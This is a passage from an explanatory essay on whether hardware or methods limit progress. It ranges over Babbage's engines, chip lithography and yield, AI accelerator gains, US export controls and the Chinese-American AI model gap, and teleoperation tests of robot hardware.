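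Precision did matter. The builders expected parts made on computer-controlled machines to be interchangeable, but had to adjust them by hand to within a few thousandths of an inch, especially in the carry mechanism. Clement's accuracy was therefore enough, but apparently only just. A smaller machine could be much rougher. By 1843 the Swedish father and son Georg and Edvard Scheutz had a working difference engine, built on a wooden frame with hand tools and a primitive lathe.

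### What stopped Babbage

Clement quit after a quarrel over compensation for moving his workshop close to Babbage's house. By then the project had run for more than ten years without a budget or delivery date and had produced one small working section. The final bill was £17,470, the price of 22 steam locomotives. In 1842 the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, advised the Treasury that the engines were useless, and the government withdrew. Swade, in *Automatic Computation*, notes that experts in Sweden and France also rejected the engines as a way of making tables. *Ideas Embodied in Metal* (2019) puts more weight on relations between skilled workmen and their employers, and on the social and physical distance between Clement's workshop in Lambeth and Babbage's home in fashionable Marylebone.

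Collier and MacLachlan, in *Charles Babbage And the Engines of Perfection*, write that the principles were sound but that construction took more time and money than Babbage could spend. This explanation is more plausible for the first engine than for the second. Clement's bill works out to about £1.46 for each part he made. At that rate the whole first engine would have cost £36,000 and the second, with its printer, less than £12,000. Babbage had inherited about £100,000 in 1827, so he could probably have paid for the second engine himself. Instead, in 1852, he offered the plans to the government, which showed no interest.

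Victorian manufacturing may still have contributed to Babbage's failure despite the rebuild, because tools affect speed and price as well as precision. Clement made his 12,000 parts in about ten years, while the museum's 46 subcontractors made 4,000 in six months, roughly seven times his rate. Fitting parts by hand to thousandths of an inch is slow, and probably explains much of the cost. With cheaper precision, Babbage might have finished before his backers lost patience. To test that, someone would have to build the engine with 1830s tools and count the hours. Bromley and Wright's measurements may also slightly overstate Clement's precision, since most of his parts were scrapped and the best-preserved ones belong to a demonstration piece.

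### The Analytical Engine

Babbage is better known for the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer that would have taken its programs from punched cards. The test can't show whether he could have built this too, because it requires a finished design and he never produced one. Robinson (2015) explains in *The Analytical Engine* that Babbage kept revising and never fully worked out the highest levels of the machine. The closest thing to a list of its instructions is a few informal notes.

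Swade and the programmer John Graham-Cumming set out to build it anyway. According to DW's *Mechanical computer* (2012), none of the drawings was complete, and the pair expected the project to cost about €12 million. Swade (2018) wrote in a progress report that until then nobody had been able to judge how complete the designs were, because nobody knew what else was in Babbage's notebooks. Swade (2019) then reported finding what may be Plan 28a, part of the most advanced version.

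The engine would also have been far larger. Its smallest version was to hold 100 numbers of 50 digits each, so its store alone would have needed 5,000 number wheels, compared with 248 in the columns of Difference Engine No. 2. Babbage planned a different carry mechanism for it, which would work out in advance where every carry would fall and make them all at once. This is faster but loses the advantage of moving one wheel at a time. Robinson has built working models of this mechanism, so it works on a small scale, but no one knows whether thousands of wheels made to Clement's accuracy would have run together without jamming.

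### Printing finer patterns

Factories make chips by lithography. A machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a material that hardens or dissolves where the light falls. The factory washes away the soluble parts, etches the surface underneath, and repeats the process for dozens of layers. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced of these machines, gives the formula for the smallest feature they can print:

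smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process and can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. For a deep ultraviolet machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) and an aperture of 1.35, the limit is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm.

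| Machine | Wavelength | Aperture | Limit at k₁ = 0.25 | Rated resolution | k₁ in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 38 nm | 0.27 |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 13 nm | 0.32 |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm | 8 nm | 0.33 |

Some of the progress in lithography comes from better methods. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* describes optical proximity correction, in which software distorts the pattern in advance so that it prints correctly. This is often combined with specially shaped illumination, and both techniques lower k₁ without changing the wavelength or the lenses.

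Factories can also get below the limit by printing one layer in several exposures, each filling the gaps left by the last. Chinese factories without EUV machines make fine features this way. Each extra step adds cost and another chance of error.

The high-aperture machines mostly replace those extra steps. They print features 1.7 times smaller, so about 2.9 (1.7²) times as many fit in a given area. Each machine costs about $380 million and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. In July 2026 Intel became the first company to ship high-volume processors made partly on one of these machines. Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, reports that the layers printed this way yield about as well as the same layers printed in several steps on ordinary EUV machines. Intel could therefore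 already make the chip on ordinary machines, but in more steps.

Other manufacturers have hesitated over the price. LaPedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, reported that month that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, considered the machines too expensive. By September, TSMC and Samsung had committed to using them, according to Leong (2026) in *ASML, TSMC, And Samsung Team Up To Solve Next-Gen Chip Bottleneck*. Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, counts ten machines in operation and argues that adoption now depends more on cost than on optics. The largest AI chips are also difficult to make on a high-aperture machine, because they are nearly twice the area it prints at a time (about 4.3 cm², half that of an ordinary machine).

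### Alignment and inspection

Each layer of a chip has to line up with the one beneath it, and the alignment error is called overlay. The newest machines keep it to 0.7 nm, about the width of three silicon atoms. The National Research Council's *Process Precision and Metrology* (1995) compared products by dividing the permitted error by the size of the part. The ratio was 1 in 1,000 for a car door, about 1 in 10,000 for an engine piston and about 1 in a million for the position of a pattern on a wafer. On a modern wafer 300 mm across, 0.7 nm is roughly 2 parts in a billion.

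Warming the wafer by a thousandth of a degree stretches it by about 0.8 nm, which is enough to matter at this scale. The machine therefore measures marks on the wafer and corrects for distortion as it prints, so the precision of those measurements limits how well it can align layers.

Chance also limits how reliably EUV light prints features. At the exposure ASML uses when quoting its machines' speed, about 34 photons (particles of light) reach each square nanometre. A square 8 nm wide gets about 2,200 photons, and that number varies randomly by about 2 per cent. If the photoresist absorbs only a fifth of them, the number absorbed varies by nearly 5 per cent. Deep ultraviolet photons carry a fourteenth of the energy, so the same exposure contains fourteen times as many, and their number varies proportionally much less. Most features tolerate the variation, but among billions, a few get far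 too little light or happen to have too little photoresist above them.

The few fatal errors are very hard to find. A leading AI chip has about 100 billion transistors, so even one fatal error per billion would put about a hundred on every chip. To be 95 per cent sure that the rate is below one in a billion, inspectors would have to check three billion features without finding an error.

Fast inspection methods can't do this. In *Gambling with chips*, published by the international optics society SPIE, the materials scientist Joseph Kline explains that his X-ray technique averages over many features, so it detects a repeated mistake but can miss an isolated one. An electron beam can detect a single defect, but scanning a whole wafer with one beam takes many months. If one beam took six months, a 91-beam tool made by the German company Zeiss would still need about two days. A lithography machine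 can expose 175 wafers an hour, so factories can examine only a small sample this closely.

### Yield

A factory's yield is the share of its chips that work. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a chip of area A has A × D defects on average. The probability that it has none is:

yield = exp(−A × D)

Manufacturers keep their defect densities secret, so the values of D here are illustrative. A large AI chip covers about 8 cm².

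| Defects per cm² | 1 cm² chip | 4 cm² chip | 8 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 82% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 67% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 45% | 20% |

Doubling the defect density from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces output of the small chip by less than a tenth and output of the large chip by more than half. A process can therefore be good enough for phone chips years before it is good enough for large AI chips.

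Splitting the large chip into two 4 cm² pieces seems to raise the yield from 45 to 67 per cent, but the whole gain comes from measurement, because the factory has to test the pieces before joining them. If it joins them untested, both have to work, and the yield is 0.67 × 0.67, or 45 per cent again.

Real yields can be much higher than the formula predicts, because designers include spare parts. Nvidia's H100, for example, has 144 processing blocks, but the main version of the chip uses only 132. With an average of 0.8 defects per chip, 95 per cent of chips have two or fewer, and Nvidia could sell most of those if the defects fell in blocks it could switch off. Defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more chips without any.

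### How much of the speed came from manufacturing

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave a breakdown at the Hot Chips conference in 2023. He said that the speed of a single Nvidia chip at running AI models had risen about 1,000-fold in ten years, and divided the gain like this (the last column converts his factors to a logarithmic scale):

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
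| Shorter number formats | 16× | 40% |
| More complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% |
| Finer manufacturing | 2.5× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% |

Cutting numbers from 32 bits to 8 makes the circuits that multiply them about 16 times smaller, because circuit size grows roughly with the square of the number's length. Complex instructions help because a chip spends energy fetching and decoding each instruction. By Dally's figures, this overhead is about 20 times the energy of a single 16-bit multiplication and addition. An instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers spreads the overhead over many operations, so it adds only about a fifth to the energy of the arithmetic. Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero.

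These figures are Nvidia's own, and the company attributes most of the gain to its own work and only a small part to TSMC, which manufactures its chips. The figures are also for peak speed. The factor for sparsity applies only to models in which two of every four weights are zero, and few large models use this kind of sparsity. The chips' power draw also rose from 235 watts to 700, so the work done per unit of energy increased about 340-fold.

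The factor of 2.5 probably understates what finer manufacturing contributed. The older chip in Dally's comparison had 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, at nearly eight times the density. Nvidia used much of the space this freed for the circuits that carry out the new instructions. Crediting manufacturing with the full rise in density would increase its share from 13 to 30 per cent.

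A 2023 study by Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues at Epoch AI allows a rough check. It found that chip speed in a fixed number format, without the special circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers, doubled every 2.3 years. That is about 20-fold in a decade, or 43 per cent of a 1,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. Larger chips and higher power contributed to this increase along with finer manufacturing, so manufacturing's share should be below 43 per cent. By all these figures, more than half of the gain came from number formats and chip design, which are partly progress in tools but do not require more precise manufacturing.

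As with training runs, much of the growth in data centres' total computing power comes from buying more chips. Epoch AI found that the speed of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, with about half the growth from more chips and half from better ones, while their cost and power use doubled each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025 and that its computing power grew about fourfold a year. More efficient hardware therefore accounted for only about a 1.3-fold increase a year, or 21 per cent of the growth.

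### Memory and packaging

A chip can compute only as fast as its memory supplies it with data. According to Amir Gholami and colleagues (2024), every two years the peak speed of AI processors grew 3-fold, the rate at which memory delivers data 1.6-fold, and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over the two decades they studied, that compounds to about 60,000-fold for processors, 110-fold for memory and 30-fold for links.

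The gap is widest when a model is generating text. To produce one token, a chip has to read every weight the model uses. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 takes up 70 gigabytes in 8-bit form. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can generate at most 48 tokens a second for one user. That uses about 0.3 per cent of its peak 8-bit computing speed. Serving several hundred users at once would keep the processor busy, because the chip could use each read of the weights for all of them.

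But each user's session also takes up memory. The model stores intermediate results for every token it has read, about 0.33 megabytes per token in this case at 16 bits, so a session of 100,000 tokens takes 33 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and the weights leave 10 of those free, less than a third of what one such session needs. Agents that work through long tasks run into this limit constantly. SemiAnalysis notes that systems serving long conversations have to move some of this data to slower memory or to disk, which helps only if they do it efficiently.

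The fastest memory comes as stacks of chips that sit beside the processor, connected to it by thousands of fine wires in a shared base. This assembly process, called advanced packaging, also requires precision, and capacity for it may run short even when processors are plentiful. In 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that the shortage of AI chips was really a shortage of packaging. Assembly failures also reduce yield. Nvidia's B200 combines two processor dies (separate pieces of silicon) with eight memory stacks. If each of the ten attachments succeeds 99 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of packages work, and each failure may waste nine good parts.

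For these reasons, counting operations alone can be a poor measure of the useful work AI hardware does. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the 8-bit computing power of its chips had grown 2.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, computing power accounts for 63 per cent of that growth. The remaining factor of about 1.8 could come from hardware improvements, such as larger and faster memory or better links between chips, or from better software. The headline figures don't separate the two.

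## What chip export controls show about hardware limits

Since October 2022 the United States has limited which AI chips Chinese companies can buy, but people in China can still read published AI research. This unplanned experiment is the nearest thing to a swap test on a whole country's AI industry, which has less hardware but much the same methods.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, has changed the rules repeatedly. These are the main changes and what each one cut off:

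- October 2022: Nvidia's A100 and H100, and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast but exchanged data with other chips more slowly.
- October 2023: the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's peak speed.
- December 2024: high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that AI chips need, and more chipmaking equipment.
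- January 2025: advanced chips that Chinese designers ordered from foreign factories through intermediaries. A second rule that month, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have rationed chips worldwide, but the government never enforced it.
- April 2025: the H20, until the government reversed its decision that summer.
- January 2026: nothing new. BIS loosened the rules and began to consider sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, case by case.
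- November 2026: large-scale rental of advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

BIS (2026) presented the last rule as a way to stop companies getting round the earlier ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, that many chips could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in just over four months, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take ten years. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027,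 to get a licence.

### What each view predicts

Chinese models should fall further behind American ones if hardware is the main limit, but the gap should stay the same or shrink if methods matter more.

The first prediction holds only if the shortage keeps getting worse. Suppose the leaders' effective compute grows twelvefold a year, fourfold from training compute and threefold from efficiency. A country with the same methods and a quarter of the computing power would stay log 4 ÷ log 12 = 0.56 years behind, or about seven months. With a tenth, it would stay 11 months behind. A steady lag can therefore mean that hardware matters a good deal but the shortage isn't growing.

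### How far behind Chinese models are

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, and by seven on average. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models during 2025. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 came within about four months, passing the score of a model OpenAI had released in September 2024. But the best Chinese models at the end of 2025 scored about 145, still below the 147 that OpenAI's o3 had reached in April.

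Estimates of DeepSeek's lag in 2026 depend heavily on the tests used. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models. On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the lag was about two months. The model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on mathematics contests, where both scored 96 per cent or more. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78. The eight-month estimate is probably the better one because CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, though CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS and has a stake in the result.

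Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, had trailed closed ones by an average of only four months since January. But the average gap was 8 points on the index, which would be about seven months of progress at Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year. The lag in months may have shrunk partly because the leaders were improving faster, not because the followers got closer in ability.

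Other measures show the gap closing. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 per cent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. Such percentages can shrink simply because the tests have become too easy for the leading models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 was a real advance. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) ranked it third on one independent index a day after its announcement in July, behind one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model.

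Four years of controls have not steadily widened the gap between American and Chinese models, and China has not caught up. These comparisons all leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released.

### DeepSeek's hardware budget

DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, the chip Nvidia designed to comply with the first rule. The final run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about two months on 2,048 chips. Josephson compares this with 30.84 million H100-hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, eleven times as many.

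DeepSeek saved this chip time through the model's design. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. DeepSeek's training run took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Meta's about 3.8 × 10²⁵. Each chip performed roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour in both runs, so DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic may have done little more than make up for the H800's slower links.

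Meta chose its simpler design to keep training stable, and it had enough chips to do so. This fits the idea that a shortage of chips leads companies to use more efficient methods. But mixture-of-experts was an American idea, and Google, which has plenty of chips, was already using it in its Gemini models.

The 2.788 million hours also do not include the experiments that led to the design. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including the slow H20s. The final run used about 4 per cent of that number.

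Estimates from Epoch AI allow a wider comparison for 2025:

| Model | Company | Released | Training FLOP | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba (China) | July | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | August | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek (China) | August | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 138.5 |

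Grok 4 took about 100 times as much computing as Alibaba's model and scored two points higher, which is less than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but even a tenfold error would leave a large difference. But gpt-oss-120b shows that a company with plenty of chips could train with about as little computing as DeepSeek. Alibaba's model beat gpt-oss-120b by nearly six points, or about five months of progress, with the same amount of computing. Outsiders can't tell how much of that lead came from better methods and how much from training on the outputs of stronger models.

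### Huawei's chips

Training on Chinese chips has gone less smoothly. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes such problems to unstable, poorly documented and buggy software, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training while they can get them.

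The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports this but leaves open whether it is plausible. That many chips could do the necessary operations within weeks, but it is hard to keep them working together for that long.

In December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that over two hours of normal service, the system typically began answering in 277 milliseconds and produced about 138 tokens a second for each user. Requests averaged 98,000 tokens, but the system had already processed and stored most of that text. DeepSeek's statement, reprinted in 金融界's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), adds that each chip brought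 in 118 yuan (about $17) an hour at off-peak prices. Huawei's chips are therefore good enough for a large commercial service. The statement gives no evidence about training, in which thousands of chips must constantly exchange results and one failure can interrupt the whole run.

The larger problem is the quantity of chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's biggest AI sites. They estimated the power of its buildings from satellite images of the rooftop cooling equipment, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s (90 per cent range 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much. By the same estimates, all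 the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 would together have less computing power than Colossus 2.

Even so, Horinger is big enough to train a leading model. If each H100-equivalent ran at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, Horinger could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks, or three and a half months at a third of that rate. Kaplan gave 10²⁶ FLOP as the limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. If the chip shortage is holding Chinese companies back, it probably limits their experiments and their capacity to serve customers more than their final training runs.

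*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the interval between Moonshot's major releases could double from six months to a year or more if it loses all the computing it rents overseas. This forecast comes from unnamed people, but they are familiar with the company and presumably know how much of its work depends on those chips.

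### What spoils the experiment

Chinese companies never had to rely only on the chips that export rules allowed at the time. They bought H800s for about seven months before BIS banned their sale to China, and DeepSeek released V3, which was trained on H800s, more than a year after the ban. Such stockpiles keep the gap between Chinese and American models small, which makes hardware look less important than it is.

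Smuggling has the same effect. Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, but smuggling is unlikely to make up for the whole shortage. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China will make for it in 2028, Huawei's output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

Rented chips were probably the biggest gap in the controls. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that in 2026 China had remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s. That is twelve times the capacity of Horinger, and nearly that of Colossus 2. The figure is uncertain because, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* pointed out in May, the cloud companies don't publish it. If China had even half that much, the controls had barely begun to test the effect of limited hardware before November 2026.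 This access also makes hardware look less important than it is.

Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, lets a company benefit from computing that somebody else paid for. While distillation was easy, it narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models and hid part of the effect of the chip shortage. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made it harder, and The Business Times reports that this is partly why the Chinese company Z.AI is late with its GLM-5.5 model. If Chinese models fall behind for that reason, observers could wrongly blame the chip shortage.

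Comparing Chinese and American models can either understate or overstate how much hardware limits progress. Chinese companies can use published methods that Americans found with far larger computers, so their models may do well even if nobody could have found those methods on China's hardware. This hides one way that scarce hardware slows progress. But the leading American companies now keep many of their best methods secret, and any lag that results from secrecy looks like an effect of hardware.

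Controls also take years to work. A ban on chipmaking equipment limits what factories can produce later, but companies go on using the chips they already have. Results from the first few years therefore understate the eventual effect.

Chinese companies also tend to have less money than their American rivals, and a lag caused by smaller budgets would make hardware controls look more effective than they are. This matters less for DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

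Before November 2026, most of these biases made hardware look less important. The lag of roughly seven or eight months is therefore better read as the effect of a leaky restriction, and a complete one would probably cause a longer lag.

### Scarcity as a spur or a ceiling

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the chip shortage to the spread of efficient Chinese models. Companies that can't buy more chips have more reason to make their models efficient, and there is some evidence that they have done so. In an earlier evaluation published by NIST, DeepSeek's models performed worse and cost more than American ones. By May 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than the closest American model of similar ability. Z.AI, while waiting for its 3-trillion-parameter model, released one with 750 billion parameters that it says performs as well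 as models three or four times the size.

But an efficient method helps a rich company too. Josephson cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that companies spend what they save through efficiency on training smarter models. If Chinese and American companies both cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three, a company with fourteen times as many chips as its rival keeps that advantage. Scarcity can speed up the search for efficient methods, but it gives a lasting lead only if rivals can't copy them, and Chinese companies have published many of theirs.

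No Chinese company led the field on Epoch AI's index at any point from 2023 to 2025, despite capable researchers and open access to much of the world's research, which supports the view that hardware limits AI progress. Josephson argues that export controls slow the discovery of methods that show their value only in large runs, and that these methods save the most compute. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

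That case would be stronger if the lag had grown with the gap in computing power, but so far it hasn't clearly grown. China was also behind before the controls began. The evidence fits a moderate version of both views. Good methods, helped by rented chips and distillation, have let Chinese companies follow some months behind with much less hardware of their own, but have not put them in the lead.

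### What releases in 2027 would show

Models released in the first half of 2027 will be hard to interpret, because companies will have trained many of them on chips rented before the February deadline. After that, the prediction from the hardware view is fairly definite. If Moonshot releases models half as often and each is no bigger a step than before, the company will fall another six months behind every year. A lag of seven or eight months at the start of 2027 would grow to 13 or 14 months by the end of the year.

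If the lag on unpublished tests such as CAISI's stays at about eight months even with chip rental and distillation largely closed off, then better methods can make up for a serious shortage of chips. Evaluators should report the gap in points as well as in months, since faster progress in America could widen the gap in points while shrinking it in months.

The US government and American AI companies tightened their restrictions at almost the same time, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes, so either could explain a wider gap between American and Chinese AI. Comparing companies within China would help separate the two causes. All of them are losing access to the outputs of American models, which they use for distillation, but only those that rented chips abroad are also losing hardware. If those companies slow down much more than the ones that own their chips,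 the loss of hardware is the likely reason. If all of them slow down equally, the loss of distillation probably mattered more.

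## Telling a hardware limit from a control limit in robots

Robots allow a cleaner test of hardware limits than export controls, which change much more than an industry's hardware. In the teleoperation test, a kind of swap test, researchers leave the robot's hardware as it is and replace its program with a person. The person steers the robot remotely, seeing only what its cameras show and touching things only with its hands. If the person can do the task, the robot's body and sensors are good enough for it, and the limit is control, the software that decides how the robot moves.

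Understanding AI makes this argument about Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus, which served drinks at an event in 2024. The hardware was good enough to tend bar but the software wasn't, so Tesla apparently had people control the robots.

### From tidying rooms to packing boxes

The best-known early demonstrations come from PR1, a two-armed, wheeled robot that Stanford researchers built in the 2000s. According to Stanford Engineering's *Project aims to accelerate development of personal robotics*, they based its strength and reach on household objects such as a frying pan, a doorknob and a jug of milk. Each arm could hold about 12 pounds (5.4 kg), and the prototype cost $50,000. Stanford University's *The making of PR1 (aka “Rosie”)* lists videos of it unloading a dishwasher, cleaning up a room, bringing a beer and feeding someone.

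The videos are weaker evidence than they look because they don't include success rates and may show pre-programmed routines. Stanford described the prototype as remotely controlled, but IEEE Spectrum's *Video Friday* could only assume that much of the action was teleoperated or pre-programmed. A pre-programmed routine shows that the arms can make the movements, but not that the cameras provide enough information to guide them.

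From 2009, the robotics company Willow Garage trained online workers to steer PR1's successor, the PR2, from a web browser. IEEE Spectrum's *The Heaphy Project* reports that they used it to fetch snacks, open beer bottles and make microwave popcorn. The tasks took much longer than they would have by hand. A visiting roboticist who knew the PR2 couldn't do these tasks by itself concluded that software was the main obstacle to robot housework.

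The PR2 cost nearly half a million dollars. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes ALOHA, a pair of arms with two-fingered grippers that costs less than $20,000. The operator moves two smaller arms by hand, and the larger arms copy every joint. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues took 15 tasks from videos of a system with two human-like hands that costs at least $400,000. ALOHA's operators managed 14 of them in about the same time. They couldn't roll two balls around in one palm, because ALOHA has no palm.

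The ALOHA robot's arms can miss a commanded position by 5 to 8 mm, yet operators threaded a zip tie through a hole 4 mm by 1.5 mm. They did this by watching the tip and correcting its position as they went. An arm's imprecision is much less of a limit when its operator or control software can see the error.

The same arms also worked without an operator. Zhao and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations of each task (100 for the hardest) and trained a program to imitate them. The program fully inserted a battery in 96 per cent of trials, put a shoe on a dummy's foot in 92 per cent and opened a small sauce cup in 84 per cent. An earlier learning method, BeT, completed none of the six tasks on the same arms, so the gain came from better control. The main improvement was to plan up to 100 steps of movement (two seconds) at a time instead of one, which gave small mistakes fewer chances to build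 up. In simulation, this raised average success from 1 to 44 per cent.

The table adds newer robots. The numbers for Figure's humanoid and for the 2025 robot from Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, come from *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026). The 2026 numbers come from RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026).

| Robot | Controller | Task | Success | Speed |
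|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR1, about 2008 | Probably a person | Tidying, unloading a dishwasher | Not reported | Not reported |
| PR2, 2011 | Person with a web browser | Fetching snacks, opening bottles | Not reported | Much slower than by hand |
| ALOHA, 2023 | Person | Threading a zip tie | Not reported | 20 seconds |
| ALOHA, 2023 | Learned program | Threading a velcro tie | 20% | Not reported |
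| Figure's humanoid | Learned program | Sorting packages for an hour | About 95% | A quarter of human speed |
| Physical Intelligence, 2025 | Learned program | Household challenges | About 52% on average | A fifth of human speed when using a key |
| Physical Intelligence, 2026 | Learned program | Running a laundry robot | On its own 92% of the time | Not reported |
| Physical Intelligence, 2026 | Learned program | Packing goods in a warehouse | Not reported | 165 items an hour |

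The 92 per cent is the share of time the laundry robot ran by itself, not the share of clothes it folded correctly. If remote operators fixed the problems in the remaining 8 per cent through the same cameras and grippers, the robot's hardware passed the teleoperation test in the cases its software couldn't handle.

### Why an operator might fail, or succeed unfairly

An operator who sees more than the robot does can pass the test even when the robot's sensors aren't good enough. ALOHA's operators watch the work directly from beside the arms, so their success is evidence only about the arms and grippers. The learned program saw only through four webcams. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time with the battery, so the webcams were good enough for that task. They may not have been good enough for the velcro tie, which was black, filled only a small part of the image and hardly stood out from the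 background. To find out, someone would have to have operators try the task while seeing only the webcam images.

In *Software and Hardware for General Robots* (2020), the roboticist Eric Jang describes a simple one-armed robot that a person steered to take clothes out of a dryer. Jang thought the robot's camera could not see inside the drum, so the robot would have had trouble checking that the dryer was empty, however good its software.

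When an operator fails at a task, the fault may be in the connection or the controls rather than the robot's body. Zhao and colleagues had six students operate ALOHA with the arms updating either 50 or 5 times a second. Threading a zip tie took 20 seconds at the higher rate and 33 at the lower, and separating two plastic cups took 10 and 16. The arms were the same at both rates, so a slow control link can make a robot look much clumsier than it is.

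Delay is just as bad. Willow Garage's workers saw the result of each command late, so its engineers overlaid the video with a virtual gripper that moved immediately, and the real one followed. The interface was an even bigger problem. A former engineer recalled that moving the arm with a mouse was so hard that people might spend five hours on one task. The best operator was a young gamer in Illinois. In a separate experiment with 48 people, operators grasped more objects and had fewer collisions when software helped plan the grasp. *TeleOpBench* (2025) provides 30 simulated tasks for comparing interfaces, so researchers can change the controls while keeping the task the same.

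A researcher can separate these causes by removing them one at a time:

- Let the operator stand beside the robot and look directly. If the task now succeeds, the cameras or the screen were the problem.
- Replace the internet link with a cable and raise the update rate, which removes most of the delay.
- Try a different interface and a practised operator.
- If the task still fails, change the gripper or give the robot a tool.

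Only new hardware would fix some of ALOHA's failures. Its motors are too weak to twist open a sealed water bottle. It has no fingernails, so it can't open a drinks can or lift the end of a roll of packing tape. It also can't open a child-proof pill bottle, which takes several fingers on each hand.

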